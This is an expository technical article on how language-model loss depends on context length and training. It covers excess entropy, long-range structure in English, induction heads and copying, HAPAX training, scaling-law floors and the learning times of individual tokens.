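- The second difference, h(L) − h(L−1), is the change in that height when the block grows by one symbol. Crutchfield and Feldman call it the predictability gain. Despite the name it is never positive, because an ideal predictor cannot do worse with more information. A value of −0.3 means that predictions improve by 0.3 bits.
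- The excess entropy, E = Σ [h(L) − h] over all L from 1 upwards, is the area between the curve and its floor, in bits.

When the excess entropy E is finite, it equals the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future of the sequence, which is the number of bits that knowing one saves in encoding the other. Crutchfield and Feldman also call it the "cost of amnesia". If someone predicting a sequence as well as possible forgets everything seen so far, they will need E extra bits in total to get back to predicting equally well. A biased coin has an excess entropy of zero, because earlier tosses don't help predict later ones once the bias is known.

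The earlier source of two random bits followed by their XOR (exclusive or, which is 1 if they differ) shows how a predictor can miss a regularity when it has too little context. Suppose the predictor knows its position in the group of three. The two random bits take 1 bit each to encode, however much context it has. With no context, the third symbol also takes 1 bit, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Seeing only the second random bit doesn't help, because 0 and 1 are still equally likely without the first. Seeing both random bits determines the third symbol, so it takes 0 bits. The average over the three positions is 1 bit with no context, 1 bit with one symbol and (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3 bit with two.

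| Block length L | Block entropy H(L) | Conditional entropy h(L) | Predictability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.667 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 4 | 3.333 | 0.667 | 0 |

With only one symbol of context, this source looks like a fair coin. The second symbol of context provides all of the predictive gain. The excess entropy is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 bit.

Prediction takes much longer to improve if the predictor doesn't know its position. After two symbols, there is a one-in-three chance that the next symbol is their XOR and a two-in-three chance that it is random. The best guess is then right with probability 2/3, and the symbol takes 0.918 bits on average. Longer contexts gradually reveal where the groups begin. Crutchfield and Feldman found that the gap between the curve and its floor shrinks roughly exponentially, which by their fit means halving about every 3.3 symbols.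 The predictability gain also rises and falls with a period of three, so the curve contains a clue to the hidden grouping. The excess entropy is now larger, because the past also gives information about position, which is worth log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Adding the 2/3 bit from before gives 2.25 bits. (Crutchfield and Feldman give 2 bits, which counts only the four possible pairs of random bits.)

Their period-16 source repeats the block 1010111011101110 forever. Its entropy rate is zero, and the only uncertainty is where in the block the sequence began. The 16 starting points are equally likely, so the excess entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The first symbol supplies 0.896 of those bits, because 11 of the 16 symbols are 1s. The next eleven together supply the remaining 3.1 bits, and every symbol after that is certain. Some starting points give identical sequences for eleven symbols, so a perfectly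 regular source looks partly random with eleven or fewer symbols of context.

Sources with the same excess entropy can have differently shaped curves. Every source with period 5 has an excess entropy of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, but Crutchfield and Feldman found that an observer needs 2.4 symbols on average to find its position in the repeating pattern 11000 and 3.2 symbols in 10101. They measure this difference with another sum, the transient information, which multiplies each h(L) − h by L, so gains that need a long context count for more.

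An average over a whole window does not show that the curve has reached its floor, because the average over L symbols is still E/L bits above that floor. For example, an ideal predictor averages 0.04 bits per symbol over 100 symbols of the period-16 source, even though it predicts the last 88 with certainty.

The excess entropy may also be infinite, because the sum grows without limit if the curve approaches its floor as 1/L or more slowly. Crutchfield and Feldman cite studies of texts including the Bible and *Moby Dick* in which the gap between the curve and its floor shrank roughly as L to a power between −0.4 and −0.6. On those fits, English has infinite excess entropy, and a longer context always improves prediction a little more.

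### The curve for English out to 10,000 characters

Scheibner and colleagues measured the curve for English in December 2025, using OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own, trained on at least a hundred times less data than the others. They tested all four on nine collections of text: C4 web pages, English Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia, BBC news, two sets of poems, and separate sets of narratives, their summaries and their analyses. They plotted loss by position, using characters as the unit of length so that differences between tokenisers did not matter. For the main comparison they averaged over 30,000 C4 texts, excluding any shorter than 4,096 tokens (2,048 for their own model), and started each text at a random point within its first 100 characters.

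With 100 characters of context, the results on C4 were within Shannon's bounds. After that, the curves for all four models kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters without leveling off. Three of them agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Below 100 characters they disagreed much more, even though the rules of spelling and grammar should matter most there. Training adds up the surprisal over thousands of tokens, so a model can score well overall while missing some short-range structure.

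Wikipedia's curve also continued to fall, but the curve for the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus seemed to plateau. This may mean poems contain little long-range regularity. However, the poetry texts were 2,048 tokens long, or about 8,000 characters, which is longer than most poems. Some of the context may have come from a different poem, which would also flatten the curve.

Two changes in the individual predictions contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty. As the context got longer, the model became almost certain of the next token in a larger fraction of cases, and its uncertainty about the other tokens slowly fell. Local spelling and grammar did not produce a similar group of near-certain predictions at short contexts, so the certainty seems to come from the longer text. Repeated names and phrases are an obvious candidate.

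The researchers also tracked their own model's loss during training. Loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. The effect was small but clear. A model early in training can therefore have a flat curve even on text with plenty of long-range regularity. The order in which these gains arrive also helps explain how loss falls with more data.

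These curves need careful interpretation for two reasons. The researchers trained their own model on a filtered subset of C4, the main test collection, so memorisation could have contributed to the fall in that model's loss. Loss by position could also fall because web pages become more repetitive towards the end.

Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range structure without using a model. For every distance d, they counted how often each pair of characters occurred d characters apart and calculated the mutual information from these counts. With an alphabet of 93 characters and about a billion pairs, the error was far below 0.0001 bits. Most of the mutual information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but a small amount remained at distances of thousands of characters. On C4 it fell roughly as d to the power −0.12, so increasing the distance a hundredfold reduced it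 by only about 40%. On Wikipedia it was smaller and seemed to drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters. This fits the model results, where the curve fell faster on C4 than on Wikipedia at long contexts.

This check supports the finding that English has long-range correlations, but it can miss regularities. In the XOR source, any two symbols are independent, so the mutual information between pairs is zero at every distance, even though sets of three symbols follow an exact rule. Other researchers have studied proxies for the mutual information between whole windows of text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* distinguishes these proxies from simpler two-letter statistics like the ones used here.

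### Long-range dependence or a hidden variable?

One possible explanation for a curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters is direct long-range dependence, as when the last chapter of a detective story names a suspect from the first chapter. If no character depended directly on anything more than R characters back, an ideal predictor's curve would be flat beyond R. Scheibner and colleagues therefore take the decline as evidence of direct dependence over nearly 10,000 characters.

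The other explanation is that the whole document shares a hidden variable, such as its topic, author or style. Each new sentence then helps the model estimate this variable more accurately, even if no sentence refers to any other.

A coin of unknown bias is the simplest example. Suppose someone picks a probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then tosses that coin repeatedly. For anyone who knows θ, the tosses are independent and the context curve is flat. For everyone else, each toss gives a little information about θ. After n tosses, the observed frequency of heads typically misses θ by about √(θ(1−θ)/n). A small error δ in a predicted probability costs about δ²/(2θ(1−θ) ln 2) bits. Substituting the average squared error, θ(1−θ)/n, gives

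excess loss ≈ 1/(2n ln 2) ≈ 0.72/n bits

Not knowing a coin's bias adds about the same loss for any coin that isn't nearly certain to land one way. The ideal predictor's average loss is 1 bit on the first toss, 0.918 bits after one toss, 0.777 after ten and 0.728 after a hundred. It keeps falling toward 0.721 bits, the average over all possible coins when the bias is known, and each tenfold increase in context makes the remaining gain about ten times smaller.

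The sum of 0.72/n grows as ½ log₂ n, so even this simple source has infinite excess entropy. *Predictability, complexity and learning* interprets such a sum as the amount of useful information the learner has accumulated. Here that information is about a single number, θ, and it grows by about 1 bit each time the number of tosses quadruples.

The coin also passes the mutual information test. Any two of its tosses agree with probability 2/3, whether adjacent or a million tosses apart, so they share 0.082 bits of mutual information at every distance. A web collection in which some pages are mostly numbers and others mostly prose would show the same effect. Scheibner and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can extend further than direct dependence.

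The shape of the curve is a better guide. For a source with a hidden variable made up of k numbers, the excess loss is about 0.72k/n bits once n is large, so the total grows as log n. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts such sources with natural language under Hilberg's conjecture, where the total grows as a power of n. A weak predictor can hide this difference by making a source appear to have richer long-range structure than it does. The paper reports that estimates from Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method, grew roughly as a power of n for both kinds of source. With a better code, the estimates still grew as a power of n for language, but only logarithmically for the source with k numbers.

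Scheibner and colleagues give another argument against the simplest version of the hidden-variable explanation, in which a document is a bag of words whose topic sets the word frequencies and whose words are drawn independently. The curve should then level off at the entropy of a single bag. Since the curves for some collections show no plateau, that entropy would have to be less than half a bit per character, or just a few bits per word, which is very low for independent draws from a vocabulary of thousands of words.

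### A hidden grammar for each document

A richer hidden variable could avoid this problem. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, proposes that each document has its own version of a shared grammar. The Random Language Model is a collection of grammars whose rules have random weights. Each rule replaces a hidden symbol, such as a grammatical category, with either two hidden symbols or a word. Sentences from any one grammar are independent of one another, but a reader who doesn't know which version a document uses can learn about it from every sentence, as with the coin tosses.

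De Giuli derives a context curve by assuming that each rule has one of two settings, which stays fixed throughout a document and is revealed when the document first uses the rule. Each new rule therefore reveals 1 bit. If K tokens use p(K) different rules on average, the gap between the curve and its floor is p(K+1) − p(K) bits per token, the expected number of new rules in the next token. New rules become rarer as the document goes on. In the theory's simplest limit, p(K) grows as K^a, with a below 1, so the gap shrinks as K^(a−1). Hilberg's conjecture corresponds to a = 1/2, and the 1/n gap for the unknown coin corresponds to a near 0.

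De Giuli read the points by hand from the graphs published by Scheibner and colleagues and fitted the formula to them. The values of a ranged from 0.09 (OLMo on Wikipedia) to 0.36 (OLMo on C4). For OLMo, the gap therefore shrinks roughly as K^−0.91 on Wikipedia, almost as fast as for the coin, and as K^−0.64 on C4, which is closer to Hilberg's rate. The fitted curves follow most of the data closely over a wide range of context lengths.

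These fits show that estimating a hidden variable can produce a curve of about the right shape, but they are weak evidence that this mechanism is responsible. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, and De Giuli adjusted some fits by hand. The fitted grammars have between 53 and 139 hidden symbols, whereas De Giuli's analysis of word frequencies suggests about 10,000. If each new rule is assumed to reveal only 0.05 bits, the number rises to about 10,000 and the fit is equally good, so the curves do not determine how much each rule reveals.

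The fits also require a floor. On C4, the fitted floors are equivalent to 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character, well above the half bit that Scheibner and colleagues consider the most the bag-of-words explanation allows. De Giuli's formula predicts that the curves will flatten soon, but Scheibner and colleagues see no sign of a plateau. For Llama and Qwen, the measured curves keep falling over the last fivefold increase in context, while the fitted curves are already levelling off. This is evidence against the fitted floors, but measurements at longer contexts are needed to settle the question.

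### A hierarchy of chunks

Text could also have structure at every scale, with words grouped into sentences, sentences into scenes and scenes into a story. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) connect this hierarchy to the overall entropy of text. To build a tree for each story, they had a language model divide the story into at most K coherent chunks, then divide each chunk the same way, usually down to single tokens.

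They compared these trees with random ones. A random division of n tokens places K−1 dividers among them, with every arrangement equally likely. For 10 tokens and K = 4 there are 286 arrangements, so specifying one takes 8.2 bits. The entropy per token is the sum of the bits for all the divisions in a tree, divided by the number of tokens. For K = 4 it is about 2.5 nats (3.6 bits). On 925 stories from Reddit, Llama 3.3's total surprisal rose by 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token.

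The researchers chose K by comparing the sizes of the chunks with those in random trees, not by fitting it to the surprisal, so the match is less arbitrary than it may seem. The best value was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for human-written ones, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry. The entropy of random trees increases with K, so it was higher for the kinds of text that were harder to predict.

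Despite this match, the tree can't account for nearly all of the information in a story, because it records only where the divisions fall. Two stories with the same tree may not share a single word. If the text determines the tree, the entropy of the text is the entropy of the tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. Taken literally, the two figures leave less than 0.1 bits per token for choosing the words. Real trees are probably much less random than the ones in the calculation, even though their chunks have similar sizes.

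The method also gives little information about the long decline in the context curve. Zhong and colleagues fitted a straight line to total surprisal against story length, which gives one average rate for stories of about 100 to 2,500 tokens. A slow fall in surprisal would appear as a slight bend in the data, which a straight line smooths out.

### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the distant context would test the explanations more directly than fitting curves. A researcher could replace everything more than 1,000 tokens back with another passage by the same author on the same topic. Most of the gain should remain if it came from estimating topic and style, and most should disappear if it came from particular names, facts or events. The researcher could also remove a single distant paragraph. If a shared hidden variable explains the gain, the remaining text provides much the same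 information, so surprisal should rise slightly on many tokens. Direct dependence should instead produce a sharp rise on the few tokens that rely on the missing paragraph.

The results of Scheibner and colleagues suggest that longer context may improve prediction in two ways. The group of near-certain tokens grows, as one would expect if the model were using specific earlier material. Uncertainty about the other tokens falls slowly, which looks more like gradual estimation of a topic or style. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a well-estimated hidden variable, such as the topic, can also make some tokens nearly certain.

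## Checking whether the in-context gain is copying

Repetition is one cause of the near-certain predictions at long contexts. Once an article has mentioned "Angela Merkel", a model can predict "Merkel" from "Angela" without any knowledge of politics. Researchers have tested how much of the gain comes from copying by disabling the parts of a model that copy, and by training models in ways that give little reward for copying.

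### The in-context learning score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced the context curve to a single number, the in-context learning score. It is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th, so a lower score means a larger gain. If a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. They chose the positions somewhat arbitrarily. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token window, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

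Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the subtraction and called the result the token-loss difference, which is +0.4 in the same example. They wanted a new name because "in-context learning" usually means doing a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. The figures below are token-loss differences, so a higher number means a larger gain.

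### How an induction head copies

Transformers use attention heads to move information between tokens. At each token, a head weights the tokens so far and takes information mainly from those with the highest weights. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raises the probability of that token coming next.

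Take the string "K 7 Q 2 K". If the pattern repeats, the next token is 7. Two heads in different layers work together to predict it:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. The position of the 7 now holds the information "after K".
2. At the second K, the induction head looks for a position that holds "after K" and finds the 7.
3. The induction head copies the 7, which makes the model more likely to predict 7 next.

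If the next token is indeed 7, the same steps predict Q. The second step uses the output of the first, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

Copying works for any tokens, even ones that never appeared together in training. Suppose a text consists of 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, followed by the same 50 tokens again. Each token has a surprisal of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits the first time. The second time, a model that copies perfectly has almost no surprisal after the first token, so its average surprisal falls by about 15 bits per token, even though the text has no structure other than the repetition.

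### The sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) to about 0.4 nats (0.58 bits) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall training loss briefly fell faster. Standard one-layer models never formed induction heads or showed the jump.

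The researchers also looked at individual tokens in the opening of *Harry Potter*. During the jump, the model got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two experiments tested whether induction heads cause the in-context gain. The first changed the attention heads so that a single layer could match on the previous token. One-layer models then made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before. The second removed induction heads from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all of the in-context gain came from these heads.

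Olsson and colleagues inferred that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They had not removed heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Other mechanisms that combine several heads could have formed at the same time.

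They suggested that induction heads attend to something similar earlier in the text and continue by analogy, with literal copying as the simplest case. In a large model, they found one such head that matched words across English, French and German. Another helped label phrases such as "purple frog" by category, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category.

### Which heads matter for tasks

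Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the task is to name the capital. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task correctly. They replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

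The top 2% of heads of each kind had no members in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, the top heads of one kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the score for the other.

This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. To test which heads matter, Yin and Steinhardt disabled up to 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling the top induction heads lowered accuracy. But in models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did no more harm than disabling random heads when they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they left the top induction heads intact.

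The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern in models above about 345 million parameters, where disabling induction heads changed it more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. A model can therefore lose much of its measured gain from context and still pick up a task from examples.

Copying might still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction heads make function-vector heads easier to learn, but disabling heads in a trained model cannot test this.

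### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the context. In "Mrs Dursley met Mrs Dursley", with each word as one token, the loss omits the second "Dursley" because "Mrs Dursley" has already occurred, but includes the second "Mrs" because "met Mrs" is new. The model still reads every token, but it isn't trained to predict those it could copy from an earlier pair.

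The researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which masked 13.2 billion of the tokens (31.7%). To test copying, they gave each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

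Training on fewer tokens could have caused the HAPAX model's low copying accuracy, so they also trained a model with the same number of tokens masked in each context, but selected at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the copying test was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the randomly masked one and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. This shows that the drop came from which tokens were masked rather than how many.

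Validation loss at the same step was 2.67 nats per token for the ordinary model, 2.70 with random masking and 3.76 with HAPAX. The HAPAX model's loss was 1.57 bits per token higher than the ordinary model's. If copyable tokens accounted for all of this difference and were as common as in training, the difference would be about 5 bits per copyable token.

This probably overstates the gain from copying, because HAPAX also trains the model to avoid repeats. Whenever "Mrs" recurs and the next token counts towards the loss, that token has not followed "Mrs" before, so predicting a repeat there is always wrong. Among the ten heads in the HAPAX model that were best at locating the token to copy, six made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

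#### Accuracy on tasks

Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks that require a new answer instead of one copied from the input, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second test that left out examples with the correct answer.

| Tasks (number) | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer left out | HAPAX, answer left out |
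|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

In the standard test, the HAPAX model did significantly better on 13 tasks and the ordinary model on 9. When the correct answer was left out, 28 tasks showed a significant difference, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of them. Şahin and colleagues conclude that models can learn to do such tasks from examples even when their ability to copy is much weaker.

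The HAPAX model's lead in the second test overstates its ability, because a model that avoids repeating answers from the examples has an advantage when the correct answer is never among them. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model classified sentiment correctly 28.8% of the time in the standard test and 86.7% of the time when the correct answer was left out of the examples. A model that had learned the task from the examples should not do so much worse when they include the correct answer.

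Tasks with many possible answers give better evidence, because the answer is rarely in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model gave the correct past tense of a verb 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. On capital cities, it was right 42.3% of the time, against 29.6%. The ordinary model did better on tasks that require copying. When the task was to pick the first of three listed words, it was right 94.9% of the time, against 19.1% for the HAPAX model.

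#### The score with and without copyable tokens

During training, the ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped as Olsson and colleagues had described, while the HAPAX model's got worse. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the difference using only samples in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token was copyable. The ordinary model's jump disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly on this measure. The HAPAX model also had a lower loss at both positions. This may be partly because non-copyable tokens include cases like "Mrs Potter", where copying gives the wrong answer.

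The timing also suggests that the jump reflects copying, because the jump was over before the models could do the tasks. In two extra training runs of each model, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens. Task accuracy with the correct answer left out stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at about the same time in both models.

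In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point put over 80% of their attention on the token to copy, but only one head did in the HAPAX model. Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model too, and disabling them lowered task accuracy, so they do not seem to need many strong induction heads to develop from.

#### Limits of the experiment

The main results come from one random seed for each model. Extra runs with two other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed the same general pattern. So did the 2.8-billion-parameter pair, where average accuracy in the standard test was 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for the ordinary model. The random-masking run stopped at step 5,000, so it doesn't measure how masking that many tokens affects task accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, including most translation tasks.

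HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Its rule masks only exact repeats, so it leaves open the broader hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that heads match things that are merely similar. A stricter version also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss and lowered copying accuracy by 89%. Average task accuracy fell to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the correct answer left out. A reduction in approximate copying might explain the fall, but the stricter rule also removes many tokens unrelated to copying.

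### What the score is good for

The token-loss difference is still a useful summary of how much a model's predictions improve with context. It takes little compute and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare three ways of building a 36-layer model. The standard model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model began with 4 layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle ones during training. The looped model had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the loss over tokens 40–60 and over tokens 490–510 instead of using single positions.

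The grown and looped models both gained more from context than the standard model and did better on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model was about 7% ahead of the standard model, but the looped model's lead had almost disappeared. In this comparison, both the score and the task results indicated that the two designs make more use of context.

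A larger difference does not always mean better predictions. A model whose loss falls from 3.2 nats at token 50 to 2.7 at token 500 has a difference of 0.5, while a model whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 has a difference of only 0.4 but predicts better at both positions. This happened with the looped model, which gained more from context than the standard model but still had a higher loss at the end of the text. Kapl and colleagues therefore also report the two losses separately.

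The score can also miss improvements. In the same experiments, it fell during training while performance on tasks with examples rose, because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones. Olsson and colleagues found about the same score for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, so the advantage was already present at token 50 and cancelled out of the score.

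Cancellation may also explain why the score captures little of the effect of function-vector heads. When Kapl and colleagues disabled these heads, the loss rose early in the text and the increase then levelled off, so much of it cancelled in the subtraction. The increase from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. These findings come from one training run per design, so they need repeating.

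### Splitting the gain

To check how much of a gain comes from copying, a researcher can split it into two parts and compare them with task accuracy:

1. Choose a fixed set of target tokens and measure the surprisal of each with a short context and a long one, such as 50 and 500 tokens.
2. Mark a target as copyable if the same pair of tokens, the previous one and the target, occurs earlier in the long context.
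3. Calculate the average gain for copyable and non-copyable targets separately. Multiply each by that group's share of the targets to find how much it contributes to the total.
4. Test the same model on tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. If a task has only a few possible answers, report accuracy both with and without the correct one among the examples.

Suppose 30% of the targets are copyable:

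| Targets | Share | Short context (bits) | Long context (bits) | Gain (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable | 30% | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| Non-copyable | 70% | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| All | 100% | 4.18 | 3.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Copyable tokens account for 79% of the gain here. Copying itself may account for less, because a pair such as "of the" recurs in almost any text and a model can predict it without using the earlier occurrence. The non-copyable group can also include some copying. A name that recurs after a different word counts as non-copyable, even though the model may be copying it from earlier in the text.

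The split also depends on the target itself, so the non-copyable group contains all the cases where copying fails. Repeating the calculation for targets whose previous token is new to the context is one way to avoid this. An exact induction head has nothing to match there, so it can neither improve nor worsen the model's prediction.

If only the copyable gain grows from one checkpoint to the next, and task accuracy doesn't change, the model has probably just become better at copying. If the non-copyable gain and task accuracy rise together, the model is probably learning to use context in other ways too. Task accuracy can rise while both gains stay flat if the model's predictions improve about as much with the short context as with the long one.

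## Reading the fall in loss during training

The gain from context is measured with the model's weights fixed. During training the weights change, and any fall in loss on the same test text, with the same amount of context, is a fall in excess loss. Which regularities the model learned, and whether it learned each one gradually or all at once, can't be determined from the average loss.

### The scaling law and its floor

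When researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text, the final losses usually lie close to a smooth curve called a scaling law. A common form, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, is

L(N, D) = E + (N/N₀)^−α + (D/D₀)^−β

(N/N₀)^−α is the loss due to the model's limited size. It equals 1 nat when N = N₀, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. Likewise, (D/D₀)^−β is the loss due to the limited amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with infinitely many parameters and unlimited text.

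In DeepMind's fit for its Chinchilla models, E is 1.69 nats (Arora and Goyal quote it as 1.61), α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. N₀ is about 47 million parameters and D₀ is about 2.2 billion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.12 bits and the data term is 0.24 bits. Halving the size term takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

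The fitted floor E may not equal the entropy of language, because it is an extrapolation and different floors can fit the same data. Suppose the losses of several models follow 2.0 + x^−0.30 nats exactly, where x is the training data in billions of tokens. The curve 1.9 + 1.09x^−0.25 stays within about 0.012 nats of it from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens, but its floor is 0.1 nats lower. Small differences between training runs could easily hide the mismatch.

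In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated the floor at a given context length by trying values 0.01 apart and keeping the one that made the loss above the floor closest to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This finds the floor that best fits the assumed formula, which may differ from the true entropy.

E also depends on the models. If every model in a study misses the same regularity, for example because their context windows are too short, the resulting extra loss becomes part of E. A different tokeniser or mix of texts would change E too.

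### A smooth curve made of steps

Abrupt drops in the loss on individual tokens can add up to a power law, which looks like gradual improvement. Suppose each of 1,024 tokens has a loss of 4 bits until the model learns to predict it, when the loss falls to 1 bit in a single training step and stays there. Suppose also that the number of tokens still to be learned halves whenever the number of steps quadruples.

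| Training step | Tokens still to be learned | Mean loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 512 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.75 |
| 64 | 128 | 1.38 |
| 256 | 64 | 1.19 |

The mean loss after t steps is 1 + 3/√t, a smooth power law, but no individual token's loss follows this curve. The curve's shape depends entirely on when the model learns each token. If the model learned the same number of tokens at every step, the mean loss would fall in a straight line.

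The same curve would result if every token's loss followed 1 + 3/√t. A researcher has to track the loss on individual tokens to tell the two cases apart.

### Learning times of individual tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, did this at a large scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. At checkpoints throughout training, they recorded the loss of the same validation tokens, each in its original context. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

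loss at step t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here τ is the midpoint of the drop, which they call the token's learning time. Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its sharpness. The loss goes from 10% to 90% of the way down in about 4.4/λ steps.

In the examples shown, a token's loss typically stays high, drops over a fairly short stretch of training and then levels off. The loss on the same token dropped at a similar time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend mainly on the token and its context. Some tokens' losses rose instead, which looks like forgetting, and the fits allow for this.

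The researchers then tested whether learning times alone could explain the shape of the average loss curve. The slope of each token's fitted curve is a pulse centred on its learning time. They placed a copy of the average pulse at each token's learning time and added the copies up. The sum closely matched the rate at which the validation loss fell. The overall shape therefore depends much more on the spread of learning times than on differences in how each token's loss drops. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later on, roughly following a power law.

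The method also worked when the horizontal axis was the amount of data (50 runs of a 290-million-parameter model, with 1 to 35 billion tokens) or model size (60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters). In a 19-million-parameter model, the reconstruction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the rate at which loss fell across four combinations of data and tokeniser.

Natural text doesn't let researchers set the difficulty of each token, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model on arithmetic expressions of length 1 to 10, with answers modulo 23. Only the answer counted towards the loss. When all lengths were equally common, the model learned short expressions first and the average loss fell almost in a straight line. The reconstruction still worked when short expressions were much more common. But that experiment changed the test set as well as the training set,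 so part of the change in the curve comes from averaging over a different mix of expressions.

#### How strong is the evidence for steps?

There is strong evidence that tokens have different learning times, but weaker evidence that each drop is abrupt. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any loss that falls once, even slowly. The average of the fits can match the average loss even when many individual fits are poor, because their errors partly cancel. The researchers also chose the trajectories in the largest set of examples because they had a clear signal. A stricter check would estimate learning times from one run and use them to align the losses from another. Random noise would not line up across runs, so a drop that stayed sharp would be real.

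Knowing when a model learns each token can help in choosing data for further training. Wang and colleagues gave more weight to samples with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from step 2,000. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. On the arithmetic task, examples were most useful when the model was about to learn them. Shifting 10 percentage points of the training mix to such examples let the model reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast.

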